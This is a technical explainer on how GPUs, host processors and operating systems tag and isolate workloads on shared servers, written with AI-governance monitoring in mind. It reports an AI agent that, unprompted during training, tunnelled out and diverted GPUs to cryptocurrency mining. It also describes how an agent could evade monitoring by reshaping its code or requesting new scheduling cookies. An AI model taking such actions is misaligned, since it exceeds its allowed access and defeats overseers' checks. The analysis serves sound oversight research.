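# Hardware-enforced workload tags and the separation of AI computation on shared accelerators

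## Shared accelerators, workload tags and who might tamper with them

An AI accelerator is a chip built for parallel arithmetic, most commonly a graphics processing unit (GPU). Companies use accelerators to train AI models, which means using large amounts of data to adjust a model's internal numbers, and to run the finished models to answer requests, which is called inference. The same chips are also used for scientific computing, according to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), because both fields rely on matrix arithmetic. One machine may run all these kinds of jobs at once, for customers who know nothing about each other.

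A workload is a program, or a set of programs, that someone runs for one purpose. A workload tag is an identifier that hardware carries with a workload's instructions or memory requests and uses to decide how to treat them. Engineers want tags so that workloads cannot read each other's memory or take each other's share of a chip. People who work on AI governance care about tags because some proposed rules would require a way to tell training from inference on a given chip. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), for example, discusses a proposed international agreement that would restrict large training runs but not inference.

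### How a job reaches the chip

Take NVIDIA's GPUs, which programs reach through a system called CUDA. In the terms of NVIDIA's *Programming Model*, the ordinary processor and its memory are the host, and the GPU and its memory are the device. A program always starts on the host. It copies data into the device's memory and then launches functions there, often as millions of threads at a time. (NVIDIA calls such a function a kernel, which has nothing to do with the kernel of an operating system.)

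The threads run in blocks, and each block runs on one streaming multiprocessor, the GPU's basic compute unit. A chip has tens or hundreds of these. Each multiprocessor has its own registers and a small L1 cache, a fast store for data in current use. All the multiprocessors share a larger L2 cache and, behind it, the main device memory. Links such as PCIe and NVLink connect the chip to the host and to other GPUs. Two jobs on one GPU may therefore run on different multiprocessors and still share the L2 cache, the memory and the links.

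Programs send work to the chip through a driver, software that turns their requests into commands. NVIDIA's driver has two parts: a library that runs inside the program's own process without special privileges, and a component in the operating system's kernel that handles privileged operations such as mapping memory. NVIDIA published the kernel component's source in 2022 but keeps the library's source closed, so Yan, Karlin and Grant (2026) intercepted the library's work at the point where it is handed over and read what the library had written (*Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight*).

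The library writes its commands into a buffer, then adds an entry with the buffer's address and length to a ring-shaped queue. It then "rings the doorbell" by writing a channel's ID number to a register on the GPU. "Channel" is NVIDIA's name for a queue plus the state the chip needs to run it, including the means of translating the program's memory addresses into physical ones. The GPU fetches the new entry, reads the commands and passes them to its compute or copy engines. To switch to another job, it saves one channel's state and loads another's.

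The operating system sets up the channel and gives the program access to the doorbell beforehand, but it takes no part in submitting work. The program does that directly, because going through the kernel each time would be slow. AMD's arrangement is similar to NVIDIA's. *User Mode Queues*, in the Linux kernel documentation, describes how a program proposes a queue, the kernel driver validates the proposal, and firmware on the GPU then schedules the queue. Microsoft's *user mode work submission* covers a variant for Windows in which each queue has its own doorbell, which identifies the queue.

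### Why jobs share, and one server as an example

Accelerators are expensive, and most jobs use them unevenly. An inference service has to respond as quickly at peak demand as at any other time, so its operator buys enough chips for the peak and leaves some idle the rest of the time. *Valve* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs batch work during those idle periods and suspends it in under a millisecond when a user's request arrives. The paper reports that, on 8,054 production GPUs, the system raised utilisation by 34.6%, equivalent to saving 2,170 GPUs, and lengthened the wait for the first piece of an answer by less than 5%. *AEGIS* (Ciorba and Delgado, 2025) describes a similar problem in training, where giving a job its own GPU isolates it but can leave capacity unused while other jobs queue. Operators can also split a chip, and NVIDIA supports up to seven hardware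 partitions on one GPU.

NVIDIA's *Workload Isolation* advises operators to keep each machine to a single tenant where possible, because putting several tenants on one machine is "inherently less secure". A tenant is a customer or team whose workloads share hardware with those of others. The operator is whoever owns or administers the machine and controls its system software.

Now consider a particular server, modelled on the DGX B300, which NVIDIA sells for everything "from analytics to training to inference". It has eight GPUs with 288 GB of memory each, two host processors, and NVLink switches between the GPUs. Four jobs run on it, each from a different tenant:

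- A customer's training job has accelerators 0 to 3 to itself.
- An inference service with many users runs on accelerators 4 to 6.
- A physics simulation with no AI in it and no deadline fills the gaps in the inference service's traffic, on the same three chips.
- An AI agent, meaning a language model that writes code and runs it to finish a task, works in a sandbox (a confined software environment) with access to accelerator 7.

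The training job runs in a virtual machine. A hypervisor, the software that runs several virtual machines on one physical machine and keeps them apart, gives it exclusive use of the four GPUs. To do this, the hypervisor relies on an IOMMU, hardware that checks and translates the memory addresses a device tries to reach. Red Hat explains that the IOMMU lets a GPU reach the memory of its own virtual machine but not that of the others or the host. Red Hat also warns that the GPUs may still exchange data over a shared NVLink fabric unless the operator divides the fabric too. The other three jobs run in containers, which share the host's operating system and its GPU driver. NVIDIA cautions that container isolation may be weaker than a hypervisor's.

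### Four questions to ask of a tag

Identifiers differ considerably in who sets them, what carries them, what checks them, and who can read them afterwards. Most disputes about what a tag can prove are disagreements over one of these points. The physics simulation's channel identifier is a convenient test case.

The kernel driver sets the channel identifier. A program asks the driver for a channel, and Liu and colleagues found that the ordinary CUDA interface does not expose the identifiers. The doorbell write carries the identifier to the chip, which checks it indirectly. The identifier selects a channel, and the channel determines how the GPU translates addresses, so the program's commands reach only the memory that the driver has mapped for it.

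When Yan and colleagues read the doorbell register back, it always returned zero, so they had to put a page of ordinary memory in front of it to capture the number. An auditor who checks the register later will also find nothing there and has to rely on whatever records the host's software kept.

### Declared, assigned and inferred

A channel identifier is an assigned tag because more privileged software sets it, not the workload. Hardware sets some other assigned tags. Many labels are instead declared, meaning that the person submitting the job supplies them. For example, Kubernetes, a program many operators use to place jobs on machines, lets users attach labels such as "purpose: simulation" to whatever they submit. Kubernetes' *Labels and Selectors* states that labels "do not directly imply semantics to the core system", and users can change them at any time. If the physics group were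 secretly training a model, its label could still read "simulation". Operators use declared labels to select and place jobs, but no part of the GPU checks them against the work being done.

An inferred label describes a job using measurements such as power draw or memory use, regardless of what anyone says about the job. For the training job on accelerators 0 to 3, the measurement might be electric current. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe to a GPU's power supply and separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Their probe exploits a side channel, an unintended physical or timing effect through which one party learns about another's workload. Tenants can exploit side channels too, for instance by timing their own memory accesses to learn what a neighbour is doing.

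### Three adversaries

Whether a tag deserves trust depends on whom one distrusts.

A tenant controls its own program, the driver library inside that program, and its declared labels. It can rewrite the library and write any number to the doorbell, but this should gain it little. If the simulation wrote the inference service's number, it would announce work on a queue it cannot fill. The training customer has more control because it runs its own operating system and kernel driver inside its virtual machine. On accelerators 0 to 3, the customer's system software therefore sets the channel identifiers, though it cannot change the IOMMU's configuration, which the hypervisor controls. Whether a tag counts as assigned thus depends on which party might tamper with it.

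An AI agent nominally has only the powers of the sandbox it runs in, which are usually fewer than a tenant's. It differs in that nobody decides in advance what its code will do. *Let It Flow* (2025), a report on the training of an agent called ROME, gives the best example. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged traffic from the training servers, some of it typical of cryptocurrency mining, and the team at first suspected a misconfiguration or a break-in. They then matched the firewall's timestamps with their own logs and concluded that the agent was responsible. Without being told to, it had opened a tunnel to an outside machine and diverted GPU capacity to mining. The account is brief and is the developers' own, but it describes mining on capacity that the team had provisioned for its own work. A tag naming that work would have been accurate throughout and would not have helped detect the mining.

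The operator controls the host's operating system, the hypervisor and the kernel driver, which assign the tags. The experiment by Yan and colleagues also shows what this control allows. They modified the kernel driver, diverted the doorbell write into ordinary memory, paused the program and inspected its commands. They then passed the number on to the GPU unchanged, but an operator with the same access could alter it first. Liu and colleagues' system goes further in one respect, since it collects the channel identifiers of batch jobs as they start and switches those channels off and on. The simulation's identifier is therefore protected from other tenants but not from the operator.

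An operator might have reason to abuse this if an outside inspector wanted to know what the machine had run. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) assumes such an operator, who controls all the software on the GPU and may declare inference while secretly training. The inspector's current probe is the only thing that operator cannot control.

Tenants also have worries about operators, and chip makers have mostly worked on those. According to ACM Queue, the hypervisor on NVIDIA's H100 has full access to system memory and GPU memory unless confidential computing is turned on. That mode extends a trusted execution environment (TEE) to the GPU. A TEE is a hardware-protected area whose contents the host's operating system and hypervisor cannot read or change. NVIDIA designs its confidential containers on the assumption that the operating system, the hypervisor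 and the cloud provider may all be hostile. However, according to NVIDIA's guide to the H100, the host sends the commands that turn the mode on and off, so a tenant needs evidence of whether it is on.

Attestation is a signed statement by hardware about which software and configuration it is running. In the version NVIDIA recommends for hosts, the machine computes a digest (a short fingerprint) of each piece of software during startup and stores the digests in a security chip. A verifier sends the chip a fresh random number, so that an old reply will not pass, and compares the reply with the values it expects.

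| | Tenant in a container | AI agent in a sandbox | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared label (Kubernetes) | Writes it and can change it | Can change it if the sandbox holds the tenant's credentials | Can change it |
| Assigned tag (channel identifier) | Cannot change it | Cannot change it without breaking out into the host's kernel | Can change it |
| Inferred label (current draw) | Can reshape its program to look like something else | Can do the same with code it writes | Can reshape programs, but cannot touch a probe that someone else controls |

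### No category called "AI"

A GPU receives commands, instructions and memory requests. These don't have to include a purpose, and the hardware has no "AI" category. When Yan and colleagues intercepted a doorbell write, they could directly observe only the channel identifier. The commands behind the write reveal little more about the purpose of the work. Large matrix multiplications make up much of the training job and the inference service, and may well make up much of the physics simulation too; Kimpson used plain matrix multiplication as one of his examples of non-AI work. Training and inference can run the same model, and differ mainly in that training repeatedly updates the model's weights. The agent's code might do a spreadsheet calculation one minute and a small training run the next, under the same identifier.

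The statement "accelerator 5 ran a physics simulation last night" depends on four links, and the hardware enforces only the first, which ties commands to a channel. The driver's records tie the channel to a process, the operator's accounts tie the process to a tenant, and the tenant says the work was physics. The inference service needs a further link to tie work to a particular user, because channels belong to a process and one process may answer thousands of people under a single identifier.

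## How processors and operating systems label running work

All four jobs on the example server also use its host processors, where the operating system and the processor give each job several identifiers. Some help to stop one job from reaching another's memory, while others only limit how much of a shared cache a job can fill. Whether an identifier helps protect memory depends on when the hardware checks it. Most of these identifiers are small numbers in a privileged register, so it is easy to assume that one provides protection when it doesn't.

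### From a group of processes to a memory request

Linux collects processes into control groups (cgroups), and the kernel counts and limits each group's total use of the machine. A container's processes normally share one cgroup, and new processes start in their parent's group. If the physics simulation's group has a limit of 64 GB of memory and reaches it, the kernel tries to reclaim some and, if that fails, kills a process. The kernel does all of this in software, and the processor has no record of the group.

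An interface called resctrl does pass a group's number to the hardware. *User Interface for Resource Control feature* (Yu, Luck and Shivappa, 2016) documents it for Intel's Resource Director Technology (RDT) and AMD's counterpart, Platform Quality of Service. Resctrl appears as a directory of files, which by default only the administrator can change. The operator creates a subdirectory for the simulation, then writes the simulation's process numbers into a file called `tasks` and its cache share into one called `schemata`. Resctrl groups are separate from cgroups, so an operator who wants both kinds of limit has to add the processes to both.

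From there the label travels to the hardware in four steps:

1. The kernel picks a free number for the group and stores it in the record it keeps for each process.
2. When a core stops running one process and starts another (a context switch), the kernel writes the new process's number into a register on that core. On Arm processors, according to the commit log of the Linux kernel (2026), it skips the write if the number hasn't changed.
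3. The core attaches the number to the memory requests it sends to the shared caches and memory.
4. A cache or memory controller looks up the number in its own table of settings and applies what it finds there.

An unprivileged program that tries to write the register triggers a fault, so the simulation cannot relabel itself. But the label identifies the process running on the core, which may not be the process that requested the work. If the simulation sends a shared database server a request to sort a table, the sorting is labeled with the database's number.

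Network cards and other devices can place data directly into a processor's cache, and this traffic does not come from any process. According to the Linux kernel documentation, an operator of an AMD system can set aside part of the cache for such traffic, and the hardware then reserves the highest class number for it. All devices share that class, so the class number cannot be used to tell tenants apart.

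### Identifiers for address spaces and virtual machines

Each process has its own virtual addresses, which the kernel maps to physical memory with a page table. Reading a page table takes several memory accesses, so a core keeps recent translations in a small store called the translation lookaside buffer (TLB). Two processes can use the same virtual address for different physical memory, so the core marks each translation with an address-space identifier, and a lookup succeeds only if the address and the identifier both match. Without these identifiers, the kernel would have to empty the TLB at each context switch.

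A hypervisor adds a second identifier for the virtual machine. The training customer's kernel can assign any numbers to its own processes, and its process 5 will not collide with process 5 in another virtual machine, because the hypervisor sets the second identifier and the customer's kernel cannot change it.

The identifiers save time, but the separation between processes depends on the kernel handling them correctly. If the kernel gave two processes the same number without clearing the old address translations, one process could reach the other's memory. Linux on x86 routinely reuses numbers, normally rotating through six on each logical processor. A process may therefore be number 2 on one processor and number 4 on another, and a different process may be number 2 a moment later. An auditor could learn almost nothing from such a number about who ran which work.

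Clearing old translations can itself fail. A June 2026 summary in the Linux kernel (2026) log mentions workarounds for "eternally broken broadcast TLB invalidation" on more Arm processors, including Microsoft's Cobalt 100 and NVIDIA's Olympus. Broadcast invalidation is the command a core uses to make all the others drop a translation.

### Intel RDT and Arm MPAM

RDT puts two numbers in one register, a class of service and a resource monitoring ID. The class of service determines which parts of the cache the process may fill and how far the hardware should throttle its memory traffic. The monitoring ID selects the counters that record how much cache the process occupies and how much data it moves. An operator can give the simulation and a backup job the same class but different monitoring IDs, so that they share one set of limits and are still measured individually.

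Arm's version is Memory Partitioning and Monitoring (MPAM). Its partition identifier, PARTID, selects the limits, and its performance monitoring group, PMG, helps to select the counters. A PMG only subdivides a PARTID, so Linux has to treat the pair as one monitoring identifier, whereas an Intel monitoring ID is sufficient by itself. Arm's *Memory system resource Partitioning And Monitoring (MPAM)* describes each cache or memory controller that can enforce limits as a memory system component. Each component divides its resource in its own way, because dividing a cache has little in common with dividing bandwidth.

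Arm and Intel also differ in where they distinguish program code from data. Intel's cache can apply one limit when a process fetches instructions and another when it reads data. On Arm, the core attaches a different PARTID to each kind of request. Linux kernel developers used this to imitate Intel's feature, but it complicated bandwidth caps, because a cap applies to one PARTID and the process now has two. Giving each PARTID the full cap could let the process exceed it, while splitting the cap in half would slow whichever kind of request needed more. The developers decided to hide the bandwidth control whenever the feature is on.

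When an operator deletes a monitoring group, the group's data stays in the cache for a while and still counts against its monitoring ID. If a new group took over the ID immediately, it would appear to own data it had never used. Linux therefore withholds the ID until the remaining data falls below a threshold, which it sets to the cache size divided by the number of monitoring IDs. For a 32 MB cache and 128 IDs, the threshold is 256 KB, so a new group may start with up to that much of another group's data counted as its own.

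### A worked example with a 16-way cache

Suppose that the host's last-level cache holds 32 MB and has 16 ways. It stores memory in lines of 64 bytes. Part of a line's address picks out one of 32,768 sets, and the line may go into any of the set's 16 slots, which engineers call ways. (Multiplying 32,768 by 16 by 64 bytes gives 32 MB.) The operator controls the ways with a mask of 16 bits, one for each:

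| Group | Mask, from way 15 down to way 0 | Ways it may fill | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference service | 1111 1111 1111 0000 | 4 to 15 | 24 MB |
| Physics simulation | 0000 0000 0000 1111 | 0 to 3 | 8 MB |

When the simulation reads an address that the cache doesn't hold, the cache makes room by evicting a line from ways 0 to 3. The simulation can sweep through a 100 GB array and will mostly evict its own older data. It can't evict lines from ways 4 to 15, the only ways where the cache makes room for the inference service. The simulation therefore no longer ruins the service's response times, which is what the operator wanted.

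Suppose both jobs use the same mathematics library. If their containers come from a common base image, Linux may load the library into physical memory once and map it into both. The inference service reads a line of the library first, and the cache stores it in way 9. When the simulation reads the same line, the core translates the address through the simulation's own page table and sends the physical address to the cache along with the simulation's class number. The cache compares the address with the lines in all 16 ways, finds a match in way 9 and returns the data. It does not check the mask, which applies only when the cache has to bring in a new line.

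The same is true of writes, if the mapping permits them. An x86 program can also flush any line it can address, so the simulation can flush the shared library line from way 9 even though its mask doesn't allow it to fill that way. Linux uses the rule in a feature called cache pseudo-locking. The kernel loads chosen data into some ways and then removes those ways from every group's mask. Programs can still read the data, but no group can fill those ways with anything else.

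If the simulation has no valid mapping for an address, the translation fails and the processor refuses the access. Page tables therefore keep the messages of the inference service's users private, and the cache masks add no protection. Changing the masks doesn't clear the cache. If the operator swapped the two workloads' masks, the simulation's old lines would stay in ways 0 to 3, readable by any program with a mapping to them, until the inference service evicted them.

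### How far Linux supports MPAM

Linux has supported Intel's scheme since 2017, but support for Arm's is still being added. The Linux kernel's *Merge tag 'arm64-upstream'* for version 6.19, from December 2025, added a basic driver. The pull request *arm64 updates for 7.1* (Marinas, 2026), sent that April, lists among the parts that make the driver useful the code that switches labels along with processes and the link to resctrl. Counters for memory bandwidth followed on 18 August, according to the Linux kernel log. In October developers added a way to reach the controls through firmware, for chips whose processor cannot reach them directly or quickly enough. OpenNET's *Latest Linux kernel releases* (2026) lists 7.3 as the stable version at the end of November, with 7.4 still in testing.

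Linux exposes only some of what the hardware can do, because resctrl was developed around Intel's chips. *arm_mpam*, the cover letter Horgan (2026) sent with the patches, describes cache controls as available if a platform is "sufficiently Xeon shaped", a reference to Intel's Xeon server processors. The Linux kernel documentation's *MPAM* lists way masks for the second- and third-level caches, a cap on memory bandwidth, and a reading of how much of the third-level cache a group occupies. Linux can use bandwidth counters in the memory controllers only on a machine with a single third-level cache and a single memory node, so a server with two host processors, like the example, would need counters at the cache.

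Virtual machines cannot choose their own labels. Marinas' list includes hiding MPAM from guests, and one of the patches forces a guest's kernel to use the PARTID that the host gave to the process running the virtual machine. So if the example server had Arm processors, the training customer would control the GPU channel identifiers on accelerators 0 to 3 but not the label on its own processor traffic. The host would also see everything inside that virtual machine under one PARTID.

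The counters are not always reliable evidence. On NVIDIA's T241 processor, a hardware fault makes them count 64-byte requests instead of bytes. Linux corrected for this in the shorter counters but not in the 63-bit ones, so the affected systems reported bandwidth 64 times too low until a fix in August 2026. Cheng (2026), in the patch series *selftests/resctrl*, proposed improving the check of such readings on NVIDIA's Grace and Vera processors by comparing the bandwidth test's result with a separate counter in the chip's internal interconnect.

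If an MPAM component signals an error, the Linux kernel driver logs it and disables MPAM, and jobs keep running without their limits. That is sensible for a feature that shares out performance, but it would be a bad choice for one that people relied on to keep data apart.

### Tags that decide who may reach memory

Arm's TrustZone adds a bit to each request on the chip's internal bus to mark it as secure or non-secure. Hardware between the processor and the memory checks this bit and blocks non-secure requests for addresses that firmware has reserved for the secure side. Caches treat the bit as part of the address, so a non-secure request for a secure line finds no match. In the worked example, by contrast, the simulation got its data from way 9 because the cache did not compare the class number.

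Only firmware at the processor's most privileged level can switch a core between the secure and non-secure sides. While the core is on the non-secure side, every request it sends is non-secure, whatever the operating system puts in its page tables. Secure software can mark some of its own requests as non-secure, for example to read a buffer that an ordinary program has filled.

One bit can separate work into only two groups, which is too few for a shared server. On an Arm host, the secure group typically holds firmware and a few services such as key storage. The operating system, the hypervisor and all four tenants would share the non-secure group, so the bit could not be used to distinguish them. Newer Arm processors add a second bit, which gives four groups, including one for protected virtual machines.

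WorldGuard, which the chip designer SiFive developed for processors based on the open RISC-V instruction set, replaces the bit with a number called a world ID. A design with 32 worlds could give each tenant on the example server its own. Checkers in front of memory and devices enforce rules on which worlds may read or write which address ranges. Firmware assigns the IDs and can also give the operating system a list of IDs to assign to its programs. A designer may attach a fixed ID to a device that does not support worlds, so that its requests go through the same checks. Any world can reach memory through a path that has no checker.

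| Identifier | Width | Who can write it | What uses it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address-space identifier | 12 bits on Intel, 8 or 16 on Arm | Operating system's kernel | TLB, at each lookup | Keeps translations apart, in support of page tables |
| Virtual-machine identifier | 16 bits on Intel, 8 or 16 on Arm | Hypervisor | TLB, at each lookup | Does the same between virtual machines |
| RDT class of service and monitoring ID | 32-bit field, though chips often offer 16 classes or fewer; up to 10 bits for monitoring | Operating system's kernel, or hypervisor | Caches when they bring in a line, bandwidth throttles, counters | Shares out and measures performance |
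| MPAM PARTID and PMG | Up to 16 bits and up to 8 bits | Operating system's kernel, unless a hypervisor overrides it | Caches, memory controllers, counters | Shares out and measures performance |
| TrustZone non-secure bit | 1 bit | Most privileged firmware; secure software for its own requests | Caches and filters in front of memory and devices | Protects data |
| WorldGuard world ID | Depends on the design; 5 bits for 32 worlds | Most privileged firmware, which can delegate | Checkers in front of memory and devices | Protects data |

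Some processors also use a tag to select the key that encrypts a virtual machine's memory. Others attach tags to pieces of data, regardless of which job is using the data.

### Core scheduling

The identifiers so far affect a request after a program makes it. Linux also has a tag that controls which programs may run on the same core at the same time. Many server cores run two hardware threads at once, which Intel calls Hyper-Threading, and the two threads share the core's innermost cache and internal buffers. Attacks called MDS and L1TF let a program on one thread read traces of data belonging to a program on the other. L1TF bypasses the check that protected the inference service in the cache example, because a vulnerable processor briefly uses a page-table entry that is marked invalid.

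Turning off Hyper-Threading is the only full mitigation for attacks between threads, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Core Scheduling*. Doing so significantly reduces performance on a busy machine. Core scheduling leaves Hyper-Threading on and allows two tasks to share a core only if they carry the same tag, called a cookie. The Linux kernel's *sched* commit that introduced the interface explains that cookies are useful because they recover performance that would be lost by turning off the second thread.

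To keep the AI agent's code from sharing cores with the inference service, the operator requests a cookie for the first process in the agent's sandbox, and every process that the agent's code starts inherits it. The kernel generates the cookie's value, which in the Linux kernel source is the memory address of a small object created for this purpose. Untagged processes have a cookie of zero and may share cores with one another, but not with the agent.

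Each time one of a core's threads needs something to run, the scheduler chooses for the whole core, starting with the highest-priority task waiting on either thread. If that task is a compiler launched by the agent and waiting on the first thread, the scheduler then searches the second thread's queue for the highest-priority task with the agent's cookie. If the queue contains only the inference service's tasks, they must wait and the second thread sits idle. The kernel interrupts the second thread to make it switch, but starts the compiler without waiting for the switch to finish. The Linux kernel documentation warns that on some processors a late interrupt could leave the compiler and an inference task running together briefly, though developers have not observed this on x86.

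The Linux kernel's scheduler uses a tag called a cookie to choose which tasks to run. Linux never passes the cookie to the processor, so the separation depends on the scheduler and needs no special hardware.

Programs have more control over this tag than over the others. A process can copy a cookie to or from another process only if it has permission to inspect that process as a debugger would, so the agent cannot simply join the inference service's group. But unless the sandbox blocks the call, the agent's code can request a new cookie for itself. The new cookie doesn't let it share a core with any other group, and it prevents it from sharing one with its former group. Cookies therefore still keep the agent's processes off cores that other groups are using, but they no longer reliably identify which processes belong to the agent once one of those processes has requested a new cookie.

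Core scheduling also does not protect the kernel's data from an MDS attack when kernel code is handling a program's request on one thread while an attacker's program runs on the other. Cookies apply to tasks, and the kernel treats its own threads as trusted. Coordinating the threads also takes time. The documentation says that core scheduling can be slower than having Hyper-Threading off on a lightly loaded machine, where the number of running threads is no more than half the number of logical processors.

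## How a label follows a job to the accelerator

The identifiers on a host processor label the processor's own work. When the physics simulation sends a calculation to accelerator 5, other identifiers label it, each for only part of the way. The simulation starts with a Kubernetes label that a person can read, and by the end only a number on a memory request identifies it.

| Step | What stands for the simulation | What produces the next identifier |
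|---|---|---|
| Cluster scheduling | Label and container name | Kubernetes picks the machine, and a plug-in from the GPU's vendor picks accelerator 5 |
| Device assignment | A device file that the container may open | The kernel driver, when a process opens the file |
| Driver context | The process's CUDA context, which holds its memory mappings and queues | The kernel driver, which creates channels in the context |
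| Command queue | A channel | The driver library, which writes the channel's number to the doorbell |
| Doorbell write | The channel's number | The GPU's scheduling firmware, which loads the channel's saved state |
| Running on the chip | The channel's page table | The GPU, when it needs data from the host's memory |
| Access to host memory | A PCIe requester ID, sometimes with a PASID | The IOMMU, which finds a page table and produces a physical address |

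The label "purpose: simulation" appears only in the first row, because the kernel driver receives only a process's request to open a file. To trace a channel number back to the label, an auditor would need the operator's records from every row in between.

Red Hat attributes most production failures in shared GPU systems to mismatches between layers, not to hardware limits, though it gives no figures. Operators often label accelerators as well as jobs, for example to record which group of NVLink-connected GPUs each accelerator belongs to. If those labels are out of date, the scheduler can give one job accelerators from two groups. The job still runs, and the operator may notice only that it is slow.

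### From the doorbell to a running command

Many accelerators contain a small processor whose firmware decides which queue to serve next. *XSched* (Shen, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes how the rules differ between chips. On an NVIDIA GPU, each process has a CUDA context, which corresponds to a timeslice group. When a group's time runs out, the GPU interrupts all of that group's running commands and moves on to the next group.

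Intel's NPU3720, a chip for running AI models in laptops, takes commands in the order they arrive. Shen and colleagues ran two programs on it, one blurring the background of a video call and one turning speech into text. Each transcription took 0.8 seconds, and the blurring had to wait for it to finish. The 99th-percentile gap between video frames (only 1% of gaps were longer) rose to 880 milliseconds, about 20 times as long as without the transcription.

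The firmware has little information about a job's priority or deadline, so XSched moves the decision back to the host. It holds most of a job's commands in a queue of its own and passes a few at a time to the chip. To let a more urgent job run, it suspends the queue. How soon the chip becomes free depends on what the hardware can do. Shen and colleagues measured the delay with commands that took 0.5 milliseconds each and up to eight of them already on the chip:

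| Level | How XSched stops a job | Where they implemented it | 99th-percentile delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sends no more commands and waits for those already on the chip | All ten accelerators tested | About 4 ms |
| 2 | Also prevents waiting commands from starting | NVIDIA's GV100 and K40m, Intel's NPU3720 | About 0.5 ms |
| 3 | Also interrupts the running command | NVIDIA's GV100 | 0.032 ms |

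In another test, two identical jobs shared each chip. Under the chips' own scheduling, the 99th-percentile response time of the foreground job was 1.60 to 2.19 times what it was when the job ran alone. XSched reduced this to between 1.02 and 1.30 times by suspending the background job. Running a job through XSched slowed it by less than 3.4% at level 1 and by up to 4.7% at level 2.

On the example server, the operator could use XSched to give the inference service a high priority and the simulation a low one. But XSched works through libraries loaded into each tenant's process. A tenant that controls its process could presumably call NVIDIA's library directly, and its commands would reach the firmware without a priority. XSched's two level 3 methods also have limits. One sets a timeslice to zero, which stops every queue in the process rather than just one. The other can stop a single queue,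 but it restarts the interrupted command from the beginning, so it works only for commands that can safely run twice.

### Requester IDs and PASIDs

A running command mostly uses the accelerator's own memory, through the channel's page table. To reach the host's memory, the GPU sends a request over PCIe, and the IOMMU checks it. The request carries a requester ID, which the IOMMU uses to find the page table that applies. The ID consists of bus, device and function numbers (a device can have several functions). Linux writes one as `06:0d.0`, for example.

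The simulation and the inference service both run on accelerator 5, so their requests carry the same requester ID. If the requests carry no other identifier, the IOMMU applies the same permissions to both jobs. The GPU's own page tables, which the kernel driver maintains, must then keep the jobs apart.

PCIe also lets a request carry a process address space ID (PASID). It has 20 bits, enough for about a million address spaces. The Linux kernel documentation's *Shared Virtual Addressing (SVA) with ENQCMD* explains how Intel processors use it with devices such as the Data Streaming Accelerator, an engine that copies data:

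1. A process opens the device. The kernel allocates a PASID and links it, in the IOMMU, to the process's page table.
2. The process executes an instruction called ENQCMD, which sends the device a description of the work. The processor fills in the PASID from a register that only the kernel can set.
3. The device puts the same PASID on every memory request it makes for that work.
4. The IOMMU uses the requester ID and the PASID together to find the process's page table, and translates the address.

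A program can write any number to an NVIDIA doorbell, but it cannot choose the number ENQCMD sends. ENQCMD also lets many processes share one queue. Each doorbell needs its own page of address space to keep processes apart, so a device has to reserve more space as the number of processes grows. A shared queue needs only one address, because the PASID identifies the sender.

A PASID identifies an address space, which may not match a workload. All of a process's threads use the same PASID on every device. A new process doesn't inherit its parent's PASID and gets its own when it first opens a device. If the AI agent's code started ten programs that each used the copy engine, the agent would have ten PASIDs. Child processes do inherit Linux's core-scheduling cookies. The kernel frees a PASID after the process exits, so an auditor would also need to know which process held each number at a given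 time.

Arm calls its IOMMU a System Memory Management Unit (SMMU). Arm's *Learn the Architecture* (2023) explains that each request carries a StreamID, which selects an entry in a table of settings. On PCIe systems, the StreamID normally comes from the requester ID. The request can also carry a SubstreamID. *External interfaces*, a chapter of the SMMU specification, lists the SubstreamID as optional and equates it with the PASID.

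For a virtual machine, an SMMU can translate each address twice. The guest's operating system controls the first translation, from a program's virtual address to an address in the virtual machine's memory. The hypervisor controls the second, from that address to a physical address. The guest can therefore arrange its memory as it likes without reaching anyone else's. PASIDs need a similar step on Intel systems. *Scalable Work Submission In Device Virtualization*, from KVM Forum, describes how the processor replaces the guest's PASID with one from the host before the work reaches the device.

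The SMMU checks only requests that a device makes. When the processor accesses the device, the processor's own page tables apply. If software turns the SMMU off, every device request can pass through unchanged, although Arm provides a setting that blocks them all.

### Whole devices and virtual functions

The training customer gets accelerators 0 to 3 through whole-device passthrough. The operator detaches each GPU from the host's driver and attaches it to VFIO, a Linux framework that gives programs direct access to devices. From then on, the requester ID identifies the customer. This tag reliably distinguishes the customer from other tenants, but it is very coarse because the customer's training run and any other program in the same virtual machine share it.

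Passthrough is safe only if the device's requests reach the IOMMU. A PCIe switch may forward a request directly from one device to another. Access Control Services can prevent this, but Red Hat's *A Deep-dive into IOMMU Groups* warns that if any level between the device and the IOMMU lacks it, operators must assume that such forwarding is possible. Some bridges also make all requests from the devices behind them appear to come from the bridge.

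Linux therefore puts devices that it cannot isolate from one another into an IOMMU group, and each group can have only one owner. According to *VFIO*, in the Linux kernel documentation, the group is the smallest unit that an operator can safely hand over. If accelerators 3 and 4 were in the same group, the operator could not give one to the training customer and keep the other for the inference service. VFIO also has a mode without IOMMU protection, which an operator turns on with the `enable_unsafe_noiommu_mode` setting.

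Tenants who don't need a whole device can share one through Single Root I/O Virtualization (SR-IOV), which makes one device appear as several, called virtual functions. Each virtual function has its own registers, interrupts and function number, so the IOMMU can give it a separate page table. Red Hat lists AMD's Instinct GPUs as an example and notes that SR-IOV, unlike NVIDIA's MIG partitions, also separates tenants' drivers.

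Each virtual function needs its own copy of some hardware, and the operator has to divide resources such as interrupts among the functions when creating them. Intel's Scalable I/O Virtualization instead identifies a virtual device by a requester ID and a PASID. Host software sets up the virtual device and handles changes to its configuration, but the tenant submits work directly. The operator can therefore add virtual devices as demand grows.

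### When several jobs share one tag

Hardware can separate two jobs only if software has given them different identifiers. Suppose the physics group's program runs calculations for two research teams as threads of one process. The threads share a PASID and, normally, a CUDA context. A driver could also put two processes into one context, for instance to save time switching between them. In either case the GPU applies one page table to both jobs, so each can access the other's data without failing any check.

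Inference services deliberately combine work in this way. Suppose 32 users' requests arrive together, and a row of 8,192 numbers represents each request at some layer of the model. The server stacks the rows into one matrix and multiplies it by the layer's weights in a single command. The GPU can then read the weights from memory once instead of 32 times. Reading weights takes much of the time a large language model spends generating text, so this batching makes the service much cheaper to run.

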